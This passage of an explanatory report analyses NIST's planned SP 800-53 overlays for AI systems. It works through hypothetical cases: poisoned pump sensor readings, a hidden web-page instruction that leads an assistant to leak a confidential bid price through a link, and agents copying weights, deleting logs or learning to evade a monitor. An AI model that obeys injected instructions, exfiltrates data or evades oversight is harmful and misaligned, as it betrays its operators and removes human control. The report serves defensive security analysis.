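- **AC-06** cites model poisoning and data poisoning, but only with identifiers from the availability group. Least privilege works equally well against someone who alters a model to get particular wrong answers, which is NISTAML.026.
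- **SA-15(01)** and **SA-15(08)** cite only evasion, although the discussion of SA-15(01) covers the reliability of training data and SA-15(08) concerns threats in general.
- **SI-03(08)** cites only model poisoning, while its discussion is largely about preventing the release of information that could help an attacker.

The identifiers for SA-11(02) are good. Those for SC-07(10) are also sound, although NISTAML.03 is redundant because its four subtypes are listed too. However, NIST supports SC-07(10) with a passage on extraction in section 3.3.2 of the taxonomy, which is about prompting generative models. The section on privacy attacks against predictive models would have been a more suitable source.

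These errors matter if organizations search the overlay by attack. A search for evasion would find CM-04, SA-11(02), SA-15(01) and SA-15(08), which mainly concern development and the analysis of changes. It would miss SI-04(02), the control for detecting an attack on a model in use, because that entry cites only the identifier for model extraction. The eleven entries cite ten of the taxonomy's 15 identifiers for particular attacks on predictive AI. They omit the identifiers for energy-latency attacks, black-box evasion, backdoor poisoning and the two "clean-label" attacks, in which the attacker cannot change the labels on the training records.

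### The 48 candidates

For the other controls under consideration, NIST gives only identifiers and names. The groups in this table are not NIST's.

| Purpose | Candidates |
|---|---|
| Access and separation | AC-03, AC-22, CA-03, SA-08(14), SC-23, SC-28, SC-32, SC-39, SC-43, SI-23 |
| Configuration and changes | CM-03, CM-04(01), CM-05, CM-06 |
| Monitoring and accountability | AU-02, AU-06, CA-07, RA-03(02), SA-08(22), SI-04 |
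| Testing and development | CA-08, SA-11(05), SA-11(09), SA-15(02), SA-15(06), SA-17(03) |
| Integrity, inputs and outputs | SI-03, SI-07, SI-07(05), SI-10, SI-10(03), SI-10(05), SI-15 |
| Origin of components | SR-04, SR-11 |
| Privacy | PT-03(01), PT-04, PT-06, PT-07, SI-12(02), SI-18, SI-19(06), SI-19(07) |
| Availability and safe failure | PE-09(02), PE-14(02), SA-08(19), SC-05, SI-17 |

Some of the candidate controls would fill gaps in the eleven entries. SI-15, Information Output Filtering, checks whether a program's output matches what it should produce, so it could support the vague call for protections in SC-07(10). SI-10(05) restricts inputs to trusted sources and approved formats. It would suit a system that takes input from factory sensors better than a recruitment system, which must accept resumes from strangers.

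NIST has already worked out three enhancements to the base controls SC-05, SI-03 and SI-04. The overlay assumes that organizations already have these base controls, but NIST may add something about them too.

The eight privacy controls matter mainly for recruitment, since pump readings rarely concern a person. PT-04 covers consent, and SI-18 covers the accuracy of personal data and the correction of mistakes. PT-06 covers the public notices that the Privacy Act requires from federal agencies, so a private employer would not normally need it. NIST has not yet marked which candidate controls belong to which scenario.

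SI-19(06), Differential Privacy, the most technical of the eight, requires an organization to add random noise to the results of calculations before reporting them, so that the results do not disclose personal data. Suppose an agency publishes the number of applicants its model has rejected. The count is 40 on Monday and 41 on Tuesday, and only one person applied in between. Anyone who knew who applied would know that person was rejected. With noise, the agency might publish 43 and then 39.

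Researchers measure the protection with a number called epsilon (ε). For any two data sets that differ only in one person's record, and any set S of possible results, the method must satisfy

Pr(result in S with the record) ≤ e^ε × Pr(result in S without the record)

and the same inequality with the two data sets exchanged. If ε is 0.1, including one person can raise the probability of any result by at most about 11%, since e^0.1 ≈ 1.105. If ε is 3, the probability can increase twentyfold, which is weak protection. A smaller ε requires more noise, so the results are less accurate.

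Engineers can also add noise during training, so that the finished model depends very little on any one resume. This makes membership inference harder, but an attacker could still imitate the model by copying its answers. SI-19(06) does not set a limit for ε. If NIST adopts the control for the overlay, a recommended limit would help assessors more than further discussion, because without one a company could add a trivial amount of noise and claim to comply. NIST would also need to clarify whether the control covers noise added during training.

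### A worked attack: false sensor readings

The following attack on a maintenance model is hypothetical, and the model is much simpler than a real one. A factory measures the vibration of its pumps. Healthy pumps average 2 millimetres per second, and pumps that are about to fail average 8. The model learns one threshold, halfway between the averages:

threshold = (healthy average + failing average) ÷ 2 = (2 + 8) ÷ 2 = 5

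A reading above 5 creates a work order. Each month the factory retrains the model on new readings and the technicians' reports of which pumps needed repair.

An attacker wants pumps to break down without warning and takes over the gateway, a small computer that passes readings from the sensors to the archive. For half the healthy pumps, the attacker changes the readings from 2 to 4.8. This is below the threshold, so nobody receives a work order. The technicians correctly report that these pumps needed no repair. At the next retraining, the healthy average is 3.4 and the threshold rises to 5.7. A pump that vibrates at 5.5 would have triggered a work order a month earlier, but now it does not.

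The attacker can then raise the false readings to 5.6, still just below the threshold. This raises the healthy average to 3.8 and the threshold to 5.9. If the attacker keeps doing this with half of the pumps, the threshold approaches 6.

#### Before the readings reach the archive

SA-11(02) gives the developers a chance to foresee the attack, because their threat model should include the path from sensor to archive. SA-15(08) directs them to analyses of similar systems, but both controls help only if someone then protects the gateway.

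Scans under RA-05 might find outdated software on the gateway before the attacker exploits it. SI-04(02) could raise an alert when an unfamiliar account logs in. If the attacker has stolen a valid password and the software is up to date, neither control is likely to detect the attack.

AC-06 would stop an attacker who had only taken over an ordinary office account, because that account has no right to change sensor data. But the gateway needs permission to deliver readings, and the attacker uses that permission.

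SI-03(08) calls for software that examines incoming data for commands, but the number 4.8 is not a command. SC-05(03) covers detecting activity outside known limits, and these readings stay within those limits.

SC-07(10) might help indirectly. An attacker who does not know the threshold may set the false readings too high and trigger many work orders for healthy pumps, which would give the technicians a reason to inspect the sensors.

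#### During retraining

CM-02 records the approved software, pipeline and settings. The attack changes none of these, so comparing the system with the recorded configuration shows no difference.

CM-04 offers a better chance if the factory treats each retrained model as a change to the system. Someone would compare the new model with the old one before installing it and see that the threshold has moved from 5 to 5.7. They might suspect an attack or conclude that the pumps are getting older. A factory that treats retraining as routine might not compare the models.

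SA-15(01) would keep the new model out of service if it failed the factory's quality metrics, provided the factory follows NIST's discussion. But the model may pass if the factory tests it on some of the same month's readings, because the test data would also contain the false values. NIST assigns SA-15(01) and SA-11(02) to training and deployment but not to maintenance, and has not yet explained which stage includes retraining, so a factory could reasonably believe that neither control applies to its monthly updates.

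#### What gets through

Of the eleven controls, SI-04(02) and CM-04 are the most likely to expose the false readings themselves, but whether they do depends on how the factory applies them. Automated monitoring would find nothing if it checked only single readings, but it would detect the jump from 2 to 3.4 if it tracked the average of all healthy pumps. An attacker could make the same increase resemble normal wear by spreading it over two years.

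In the taxonomy, this is probably clean-label poisoning (NISTAML.012), because the attacker changes the readings but not the technicians' reports. That is one of the identifiers that no entry in the outline cites, so a factory that searched for it there would find no controls.

The candidate controls would help the factory somewhat. SI-10 rejects impossible values, such as a negative vibration, but it would accept 4.8 because that value is plausible. SI-10(05) accepts only trusted sources, but the gateway is one of them. SI-07 could expose the changes if each sensor cryptographically signed its readings before they reached the gateway, though many simple sensors lack the computing power to do this. Once the factory had discovered the intrusion, good provenance records under SR-04 would at least let it identify and discard everything that came through the gateway.

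Vassilev and colleagues caution that many defences against attacks on machine learning are based on practical experience and have no mathematical guarantee, so new techniques may defeat them. The factory therefore needs evidence that the attacker cannot reach. A technician could measure a few pumps each month with a handheld meter and compare the results with the archive. The factory could also keep a fixed set of old readings offline and test every new model on it. The poisoned model would miss failing pumps that its predecessor had recognized. NIST describes neither check in the outline, but the factory could include both in its quality metrics under SA-15(01) and apply them to every retraining.

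## The generative AI overlay

As of 2 December 2026, the NIST project page still listed no draft of the generative AI overlay, which is planned as IR 8605B. So far, NIST has described the use case, listed its risks and suggested controls for one of them, model poisoning.

Pillitteri and Vassilev describe the overlay's use case as an organization's own staff using a language model for internal work, such as writing summaries and analysing data. A chatbot for customers would probably fall outside the overlay. Outsiders cannot prompt an internal assistant directly, but they may be able to write text that it processes.

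### How retrieval-augmented generation works

All the configurations NIST describes use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search system passes relevant text to the model along with the question. According to NIST's glossary entry for *retrieval-augmented generation*, this changes what the model can draw on without retraining it.

NIST has built such an assistant itself, so that staff at its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence can search the agency's publications. Booth, Grayson and colleagues (2025), in *Developing the NCCoE Chatbot*, describe how it works:

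1. A program extracts the text of each document, page by page, and splits it into chunks.
2. An embedding function turns each chunk into a vector, a list of 768 numbers. Chunks with similar meanings get vectors that are close together.
3. When someone asks a question, the same function turns the question into a vector, and a database ranks the chunks by how close they are to it.
4. The model answers the question from the closest chunk, then revises its answer after reading the second and the third.
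5. The model checks whether the chunks support the final answer. If they do not, the user never sees it.

A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

similarity(q, d) = (q · d) ÷ (|q| × |d|)

Suppose that vectors have only two numbers and a question has the vector (1, 0). A passage from the staff manual with the vector (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.8. A page from an unknown website with the vector (0.96, 0.28) scores 0.96 and ranks first. The formula measures only meaning, not who wrote the page, so an outsider who writes about the right topic has a good chance of having their text passed to the model.

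### Six configurations

Pillitteri and Vassilev distinguish two places to host the model and three sources of documents, which gives six configurations.

| Documents | Model on the organization's premises | Model at an outside company |
|---|---|---|
| Local only | The organization can control the documents, the search system, the model and the logs. | Questions and excerpts from internal documents go to the provider, which controls the model and its own logs. |
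| Local and web | Outsiders can write part of what the model reads, alongside internal documents. | Outsiders can write part of what the model reads, and internal excerpts go to the provider. |
| Web only | Outsiders write everything the search system finds, but it finds no internal documents. | Outsiders write everything the search system finds, and the provider receives the questions. |

Outsiders can influence the model's input if web pages are added to it. Moving the model to a provider lets that company see what staff send to the model.

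NIST's own chatbot belongs in the first cell. Booth and colleagues ruled out commercial models because of the cost and because providers may store users' questions and train on them. They hosted a model locally instead. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, ran too slowly on their hardware, so they used the version with 70 billion.

Even a purely local collection can contain text from outsiders, such as emails, job applications and suppliers' offers. An organization that trusts everything on its own server would overlook this. In the web-only configurations, the question itself may be confidential. For example, an employee who asks about the debts of a company her employer plans to buy reveals the plan to anyone who sees the question.

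An organization that uses an outside provider depends on settings and contracts for much of its protection. An August 2026 NIST draft guide on a different use of AI advises organizations to review a tool's settings for data retention, training, access control and confidentiality before submitting sensitive information, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Drafts Guide for Using AI in Cyber Framework Assessments*. The provider may also replace the model with a newer version, and the organization's own change control cannot prevent this.

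The provider may rent its computers from a third company. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* reports that NIST's draft SP 800-239 treats security in a shared AI data centre as the joint responsibility of its operator, its tenants and the model owners. An overlay for all six configurations would have to specify which of these parties implements each control.

### The risks on NIST's list

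Pillitteri and Vassilev list 13 risks for generative AI without defining or ranking them. The grouping in this table is not theirs.

| Concern | Entries on the list |
|---|---|
| Corruption of the model or its data | Data poisoning, targeted poisoning, backdoor poisoning, model poisoning, training data attacks |
| Malicious instructions | Prompt injection, indirect prompt injection |
| Leaks | Data extraction, prompt extraction, membership inference, leaks from users' interactions |
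| Other effects | Compromise of connected resources, "misaligned objects" |

Prompt extraction means getting a model to reveal the instructions its operator gave it. "Misaligned objects" may be an error for "misaligned outputs," which would be answers that serve an attacker's purpose.

An organization that only uses a finished model can do little about poisoning during training. But Booth and colleagues also use "data poisoning" to mean tampering with the documents that an assistant searches. This kind of poisoning is easier, since a false page can affect answers as soon as the search system finds it, without anyone retraining the model.

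### A hidden instruction in a web page

In a hypothetical case, a port authority hosts a language model on its own premises and lets it search internal files and the web. The authority is about to invite bids for dredging its harbour. A confidential memo gives the highest price the authority is willing to pay.

An analyst asks the assistant for an overview of dredging companies in the region. The search system finds three relevant texts: a trade magazine article, a page from one company's website and the confidential memo. It can find the memo because its account has access to every file on the server, although the analyst does not.

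The company has put an instruction in its web page, in text that human visitors cannot see. The instruction directs any AI assistant to add a link to its answer and to put whatever the assistant has read about prices into the link's address. The model follows the instruction, and the analyst sees an ordinary overview with a link marked "more information". When she clicks on the link, her browser sends the address to the company's server, and the company learns the authority's highest price.

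This is indirect prompt injection. Nobody broke into the server or stole a password, and the analyst did nothing unusual.

NIST has not said which controls it would choose against this attack, so the five below are illustrative. SI-10, AC-04, AC-06 and SI-04 are in the moderate baseline, so an organization that meets NIST's assumption would already have them in some form.

#### SI-10: input validation

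SI-10, as quoted in Open Security Architecture's *SI-10 Information Input Validation*, requires an organization to check the validity of the inputs it specifies. Valid inputs match a defined format and content, such as a length or a range of numbers. Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 SI-10* reproduces an example in which a field accepts only numbers from 1 to 100, so software can reject "387" and "abc".

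Software can do this because someone has defined every acceptable input in advance. Nobody can write such a definition for web pages about dredging. The hidden instruction is written in ordinary, grammatical sentences, and the same words might be harmless elsewhere, such as in a security manual that quotes them as a warning.

NIST also recommends screening inputs before they reach an interpreter, a program that carries out commands. According to West Texas A&M's *SI-10 Information Input Validation*, this keeps the interpreter from running content as commands. Database software can separate the two because its commands have a fixed grammar and a program can pass it a user's text separately as data. But a language model receives the operator's instructions, the analyst's question and the web page as one sequence of text. Developers can label the page as data, but the model may still follow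 instructions inside it.

SI-10 can still help at the port. Software could remove any text that a human visitor would not see, which would remove the hidden instruction from this page but would not catch the same instruction if a company put it in a visible footnote.

SI-10 also has a blank where the organization lists the inputs it will check. If the authority lists only the box where staff type questions, it can pass an assessment without checking any web pages. NIST's overlay could fill in the blank with users' prompts, retrieved documents and search results. An assessor could then ask for evidence that each is checked, although the overlay would still have to explain what makes free text valid.

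#### AC-06: least privilege

The port's search system violates least privilege because it can read files that the person asking the question is not allowed to read. If it searched only the files the analyst can access, it would not find the memo, and the hidden instruction could not cause the price to leak.

AC-06 would not help if one of the authority's negotiators asked the same question. She needs the memo for her work, so the search system may properly retrieve it for her. The authority could reduce this risk by requiring her to select the memo each time she wants the assistant to use it.

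#### AC-04: information flow

AC-06 settles who may read the memo, while AC-04 can restrict where its contents go afterwards, both inside the system and beyond it.

The port would first need a rule for text that combines several sources. NIST offers a starting point in SA-08(09), an enhancement on trusted components. It makes the conservative assumption that a component with several parts is only as trustworthy as the least trustworthy part, and adds that layers of defence do not change this. The same reasoning can apply to an assistant's answer:

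trust in the answer = min(trust in each source)

secrecy of the answer = max(secrecy of each source)

The analyst's answer draws on a stranger's web page and a confidential memo, so it is both untrustworthy and secret. The authority could stop this leak by prohibiting such answers from containing anything that contacts an outside server, including links, or by running separate assistants, one for the web and one for internal files.

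Separate assistants would be less convenient, because staff who want to compare the memo with market prices would have to combine the two answers themselves. Some would paste the memo into the web assistant to save time, which would again put the secret and the malicious page in the same assistant.

#### SI-15: output filtering

SI-15 aims to detect extraneous content by comparing a program's output with what is expected, keep that content off the screen and alert monitoring tools, according to Open Security Architecture. Each organization chooses which programs to check. *SI-15*, a guide from the vendor UpGuard, lists no baseline for the control. If that is right, most organizations have SI-15 only if they chose it themselves, and NIST would add a requirement by including it in the overlay.

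"Expected content" is easier to define for a payroll program than for an assistant. A price, for example, looks normal in an overview of dredging companies. The port could check for more specific things, such as links to unapproved websites or the exact figure from the memo. This would stop the leak in the example, but a filter that searched for "4,200,000" might miss "a little over four million".

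NIST's chatbot uses the model itself as a filter. Booth and colleagues use this approach against both prompt injection and invented answers. To catch invented answers, the model judges whether the retrieved text supports the response. This test would probably fail at the port, because the retrieved text includes the memo, which supports the price. The filter also has to read the malicious page to make its judgement, which gives the hidden instruction a second chance to work.

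#### SI-04: monitoring

SI-04 requires an organization to monitor its system for attacks and unauthorized connections. Monitoring software might detect an unusually long web address or a request to a website that nobody at the port had visited before. By then the request has already leaked the price, so the software can only block later leaks.

Monitoring is more useful for the investigation. If the logs contain the question, the retrieved texts and the answer, the authority can find the malicious page and identify everyone whose answers drew on it. Ordinary server logs would record only that the analyst visited a company's website. The more detailed logs would also contain excerpts from confidential documents, so they need as much protection as the documents. Booth and colleagues were still considering more extensive security logging for NIST's chatbot when they wrote their draft.

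### How well defences against injection hold

Booth and colleagues do not report how many injections their filter stops, and they leave rigorous testing of it to later work. They did test the quality of the chatbot's answers, using about 100 questions and a language model as the judge. The judge often gave empty answers a score of 0.2. Grading answers is a different task from detecting attacks, but this result is a reason for caution about using one model to check another.

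In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from several AI companies and universities tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model break its safety rules. The defences included special instructions to the model, additional training and separate filters. Most of their developers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, more than 90% of the attacks succeeded against most of the defences.

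The original tests mainly used fixed collections of attacks. A real attacker can change the wording after each failure, so a low attack success rate on a fixed collection is weak evidence of safety.

The result does not mean that nine out of ten malicious web pages would work against the port. The dredging company cannot see the assistant's answers and may not know which defence it has to overcome. But it can publish many pages. If a filter stops 95% of malicious pages and each of 20 pages has an independent chance of getting through, the probability that at least one does is

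1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

Filters still stop careless attackers and make attacks harder for others, but an organization cannot rely on a filter alone to protect a confidential document.

### Limiting the damage

Controls on access and data flow can work even when the model follows a malicious instruction. In its catalogue, NIST explains under SA-08(14), least privilege, that restricting a component to what it needs limits the security impact if it fails, is corrupted or is misused. A successful injection counts as misuse of the assistant in this sense.

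Some invented numbers for the port show how much this can matter. Suppose a malicious page gets into the material for 1,000 answers, and the model follows its instruction in 900 cases. The search system also retrieves a confidential document for a fifth of the answers, and half the users click on the link. If these events are independent, the result is

900 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 90 leaks

A better filter that halved successful injections would reduce the leaks to 45. Tighter access rights that cut the share of answers with a confidential document from 20% to 2% would reduce the leaks to 9, with no improvement to the model or the filter. If the authority also removed links to outside websites, it would close this route.

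Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues tested a stricter version of this idea in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Their system, CaMeL, tracks where each piece of data came from and enforces rules about where it may go, using ordinary software outside the model. They tested it on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks, such as handling email, in which assistants take actions. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with a security guarantee, compared with 84% for a system without the defence. The guarantee depends on someone deciding in advance which data may go where, which would be difficult for an organization with poorly sorted files.

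Limits on data flow also do little to keep answers accurate. The dredging company could instead have hidden an instruction to describe it as the most reliable bidder and leave out its late projects. No confidential information would leave the port, so AC-04 and AC-06 would have nothing to block. For staff who use an assistant mainly to write summaries, this kind of manipulation may be the more common danger.

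NIST's chatbot gives the source page for each answer so users can check it. Booth and colleagues consider the risk from false answers minimal for an internal audience because they assume NIST's researchers will notice errors. This assumption is plausible for experts who search their own agency's publications. The port's analyst knows less about the dredging companies, which is why she asked, and a citation to a company's own website would look normal to her.

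## The overlay for AI developers

NIST plans a separate overlay, IR 8605C, for organizations that build AI models. As of 2 December 2026, its project page listed no draft.

The other overlays select controls for the risks of a particular use of AI, such as an internal assistant. For developers, NIST proposes mapping SP 800-53 to two guides it had already issued, SP 800-218A on secure software development and Draft AI 800-1 on misuse. A developer who follows a practice in one of the guides could then look up the corresponding controls, and an assessor could check those controls with the procedures in SP 800-53A. NIST describes the mapping as "resources pending", so it probably depends on staff and money.

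### The two guides

NIST finalized SP 800-218A, *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), in July 2024. It adds advice on AI to the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), NIST's general guide to writing software with fewer security flaws. A dual-use foundation model is a large general-purpose model that is good, or could easily become good, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public safety, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon.

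Engineers can track every version of ordinary program code, but it is hard to record all the data and processing that produced a model's trained weights. Booth and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply secure practices fully where they can and to document the parts they cannot cover.

Each task in the guide has a code and a suggested priority. PS.1.3 is a task in the "Protect Software" group, and PS.1.3.R4 is its fourth recommendation. The letter C marks something an organization should only consider, and N marks a note. Booth and colleagues stress that organizations should choose tasks according to risk, cost and feasibility rather than treat the guide as a checklist. They link the tasks to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, its attack taxonomy and a list of common flaws in language model applications, but not to individual SP 800-53 controls.

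SP 800-218A covers development, from collecting data to building a model into other software. It leaves out deployment and operation and deals only with cybersecurity.

AI 800-1 is still a draft. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) is the second public version, and the consultation on it closed on 15 March 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation. NIST still called it a draft on its use-case page in January 2026. The guidelines concern people who deliberately use a model to harm the public, for instance by developing a chemical weapon or making sexual images of real people without their consent. NIST sets developers seven objectives:

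1. Identify potential misuse.
2. Plan how to manage it.
3. Protect the model from unauthorized access, if necessary.
4. Measure the risk of misuse.
5. Mitigate the risk before deployment.
6. Monitor and respond to misuse.
7. Disclose how the organization manages the risk.

NIST chose both guides for the overlay even though they originated in Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump had revoked in January 2025.

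The guides overlap most in the third objective, where NIST suggests using SP 800-53 and the SSDF to judge how likely a break-in is. SP 800-218A helps a developer protect a model from attackers, while most of AI 800-1 is about preventing users from harming other people with the model.

### What a developer has to protect

A developer has more kinds of assets to protect than an organization that only uses a finished model.

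| Asset | What could go wrong | Advice in SP 800-218A |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | False records teach the model errors or hidden behaviour. | Look for signs of poisoning and tampering before use (PW.3.1). |
| Test data and evaluation sets | A leaked set of test questions gets into the training data, so the model scores better than it should. | Protect the data from unauthorized access and changes (PS.1.2). |
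| Model weights | A thief runs the model without the developer's safeguards. | Restrict access and monitor for changes (PS.1.3). |
| Configuration | An altered setting makes the model behave differently. | Keep it separate from training and test data (PS.1.3). |
| Reward model, which scores another model's answers during training | Someone alters the scores, so training encourages the wrong answers. | Store it separately from the main model and the data (PS.1.1). |
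| Training pipeline | An intruder changes the programs that prepare the data. | Apply least privilege and monitor activity continuously (PO.5.1). |

Evaluation sets also matter for AI 800-1, because developers use them to test whether a model has dangerous abilities. NIST advises developers to avoid overlap between training and evaluation data and to measure any that remains.

Booth and colleagues recommend monitoring the confidentiality of weights only for closed models, but their integrity for all models. Once a developer publishes its weights for anyone to download, their confidentiality no longer matters, but users still need to know that nobody has altered their copy.

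### Mapping the practices for weights

NIST has not published any of its mapping, so the matches here are illustrative. Suppose a company trains a language model with 70 billion parameters, keeps the weights secret and sells access through a website. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up 140 gigabytes.

| Recommendation in SP 800-218A | Nearest controls | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict access to weights by least privilege (PS.1.3.R3) | AC-06 | Exact |
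| Add further protections for weights in proportion to the risk, such as encryption, hashes and multi-party authorization (PS.1.3.R4) | SC-28(01), SI-07, AC-03(02) | Exact, if the company names the weights in the blanks |
| Permit only indirect access to weights (PS.1.1.R4) | AC-03, AC-06 | Partial |
| Give customers hashes or digital signatures for the model (PS.2.1.R1) | SA-10(01), SI-07 | Partial |
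| Decide whether a model trained on sensitive data needs the same access limits as the data (PS.3.2.R2) | RA-02, AC-16 | Absent |

The exact matches still need work. AC-03(02), Dual Authorization, would stop one dishonest engineer from exporting the weights alone, but it isn't in any security baseline, so the company would have to choose to adopt it. SC-28(01) covers encrypting stored information, but a running model's weights have to be readable in the computer's memory. Booth and colleagues want developers to limit direct access wherever a model is stored or running, so the overlay would also need a control for running models, such as SC-39, Process Isolation, which keeps programs out of one another's memory.

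With indirect access, engineers would send requests to a service that runs the model and would never open the weights file. AC-06 allows whatever access a person's work requires, so an engineer with a good reason could still open it. Booth and colleagues ask developers to consider preventing all human access to weights. NIST could add this suggestion to the non-binding discussion of AC-06.

SA-10(01) requires an organization to have its developers provide a way to verify the integrity of software and firmware. Weights are data that a program loads, so a strict reader might say the enhancement does not apply to them. SI-07 does cover information, but it concerns changes on the organization's own systems, so it does not require the organization to give customers a way to check what they have downloaded.

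If a company trains a model on patients' records, the model might repeat parts of them, and anyone who can query it could try to extract them. RA-02 requires the company to categorize its information, and AC-16 lets it attach security labels, but neither requires the model's weights to inherit the restrictions on its training data. The company could therefore restrict the records to ten doctors but treat the weights as ordinary software and let 200 engineers query the model.

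AI 800-1 adds advice on theft. NIST recommends protections against the removal of large amounts of data, such as weights, which fits SC-07(10), Prevent Exfiltration. The size of the file helps the defender here. Over a connection of 10 gigabits (1.25 gigabytes) per second, copying the company's weights takes

140 ÷ 1.25 = 112 seconds

If the company limited outgoing traffic from the training network to 2 gigabytes a day, the same theft would take 70 days, and the staff would have that long to notice it. SC-07(10) does not mention such a limit, but NIST could suggest one in the overlay.

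NIST also advises developers to adjust or halt development if a model's safety depends on secrecy they cannot maintain. The closest control is CA-06, which requires a senior official to authorize a system before it operates. The match is partial because one authorization can cover a training system that the company then uses to build several models with very different levels of risk.

### Misuse that harms outsiders

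Suppose a customer with an ordinary paid account asks the company's model, over several weeks, to help him plan a cyberattack on a hospital. He logs in with his own password. The weights stay secret, the service keeps running and nobody alters a file. The attack harms the hospital, which has no dealings with the company.

In AI 800-1, NIST distinguishes unauthorized access, such as a break-in, from unauthorized use, in which someone uses legitimate access for a forbidden purpose. Practice 6.1 directs developers to monitor for such misuse. NIST suggests scanning automatically first and then having people check the results. If a developer has 2 million conversations a day and its software flags one in a thousand, staff have 2,000 to read, which takes 100 hours a day at three minutes each.

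The closest control, SI-04 (System Monitoring), is a partial match because it requires an organization, among other things, to identify unauthorized use of its system. The company could define unauthorized use to include breaches of its terms of service, and an assessor could then ask how the company looks for such breaches.

It covers only the company's own systems, though. If the company published the weights, the customer could run the model at home and the company would have no record of his questions. NIST recommends asking the platforms that distribute a model to watch for misuse and share what they find. It also suggests working with cloud providers, outside researchers and law enforcement. SP 800-53 controls can require the company to monitor its own service, but they do not apply to an independent website that hosts copies of the model.

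The impact rating is also a problem, because FIPS 199 rates the harm from a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, and in this case the company loses none of them. A model could therefore rate low and still be very useful to the hospital's attacker, even though NIST's catalogue does take harm to individuals, other organizations and the nation into account.

At least one control enhancement, SC-07(09), protects outsiders directly. It requires an organization to detect and block outgoing traffic that threatens external systems, although no security baseline includes it. It would help if the company's model attacked the hospital over the network, but not if the customer read the model's advice on his screen and launched the attack from another computer.

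### Incidents without an attacker

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued ten voluntary Key Practices for incidents in the training and evaluation of AI agents. The practices followed several incidents in which agents under test had acted beyond their limits, including the July breach of the AI platform Hugging Face. ExecutiveGov reports that the agencies use the term "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence" because a recent executive order requires it in official communications.

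The main audience is organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* quotes CISA as specifically mentioning "pre-deployment, cutting edge SI agents with reduced safeguards".

The legal publication National Law Review gives the agencies' definition of an "SI control incident". In such an incident, one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures an operator uses to define the scope of the task or ensure human oversight. "Control" here means people's control over an agent, not a control in SP 800-53. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it. A "near-miss" is an event that did not become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

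The agencies contrast this with the definition of an incident in federal law, 44 U.S.C. § 3552(b)(2). That definition covers an occurrence that, without lawful authority, actually or imminently jeopardizes the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or an information system. It also covers a violation or imminent threat of violation of law, security policies, security procedures or acceptable use policies.

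| | Incident under federal law | Control incident |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the AI system | Usually the target, if AI is involved | The source |
| Adversary | Possible, but the law does not require one | None directed the action |
| What suffers | Information, a system, or compliance with law or security policy | The operator's limits on the task, or human oversight |

The same event can meet both definitions. If an agent breaks into another company's server without being told to, the break-in is a control incident for its operator and an ordinary cybersecurity incident for the other company. An agent's violation of its operator's security policy may also meet the second part of the legal definition, even if no information leaks.

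The definition of a control incident excludes prompt injection and the effects of a deliberate backdoor, because in both cases an adversary supplied the instruction. An agent that sends a secret file to a stranger has caused a control incident if it chose to do so, but not if it followed an instruction hidden in a web page. Investigators may therefore have to read an agent's whole input before classifying what it did.

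The ten practices fall into five stages. The matches to SP 800-53 in this table are again illustrative, and an asterisk marks an entry outside the moderate baseline.

| Stage | Examples of the agencies' advice | Related controls |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Give agents only the access they need, use computing environments once, and let agents reach only approved network addresses through a monitored gateway. | AC-06, SC-07(05), SC-07(08), SI-14* |
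| Detect | Monitor the model, its surrounding software, the computer and the network, and keep agents away from the logs. | SI-04, AU-09 |
| Respond | Preserve weights and logs, shut down the agents involved automatically, and pause similar ones. | AU-11, IR-04, IR-04(05)* |
| Recover | Rebuild from verified copies and check that the shutdown mechanisms work before restarting. | CM-02, CP-10 |
| Report | Notify affected parties and the government, and share information with the public where appropriate. | IR-06, IR-04(08)* |

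Much of the advice is ordinary security practice, but it treats the AI agent as the possible attacker. The agencies tell developers to expect agents to often find and exploit configuration mistakes. They also recommend watching for ways an agent could copy its own weights or run a model without monitoring. Investigators should have people verify the key facts and cross-check them with models from a different family, since a model's own account may be wrong.

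Preserving the evidence is especially important because an AI system may respond differently to similar inputs, which may prevent investigators from reproducing an incident. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants discussed this problem at a NIST workshop in May 2026.

One recommendation has no clear counterpart in SP 800-53. Recovery from an incident during training should neither reinforce the behaviour that caused it nor make later misbehaviour harder to detect. Suppose an agent opens a forbidden file and a monitor flags it. If the developers then train the agent with a penalty for each alert, it may learn to avoid the monitor and keep opening the file. CP-10 requires an organization to restore a system to a known state, but it does not cover the choice of penalty.

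### What the overlay could cover

Each AI overlay is to focus on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of models and their infrastructure. Digital Health Insights, a health technology publication, gives this account of the concept paper. If NIST keeps to this plan, the developer overlay would cover some control incidents well and others only indirectly:

- **An agent copies its weights to an outside server.** The developer loses the confidentiality of an asset that the overlay is meant to protect.
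- **An agent deletes the logs of its own activity.** This is a loss of integrity and availability.
- **An agent breaks into another company's server.** The developer's information may be intact, and the loss falls on the other company.
- **An agent makes an unauthorized payment.** The agencies cite financial transactions as an example of a control incident outside the cyber domain. The bank's records may be accurate and its systems undamaged.

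The overlay could still help prevent the last two. An agent that can reach only approved addresses has fewer ways to attack a stranger's server or open a bank's website, however the event is later classified. The overlay would help less with detection and reporting, because staff who look only for damage to their own systems may miss a successful attack on someone else's. NIST's attack identifiers would not help them search either, because each refers to an attacker's action.

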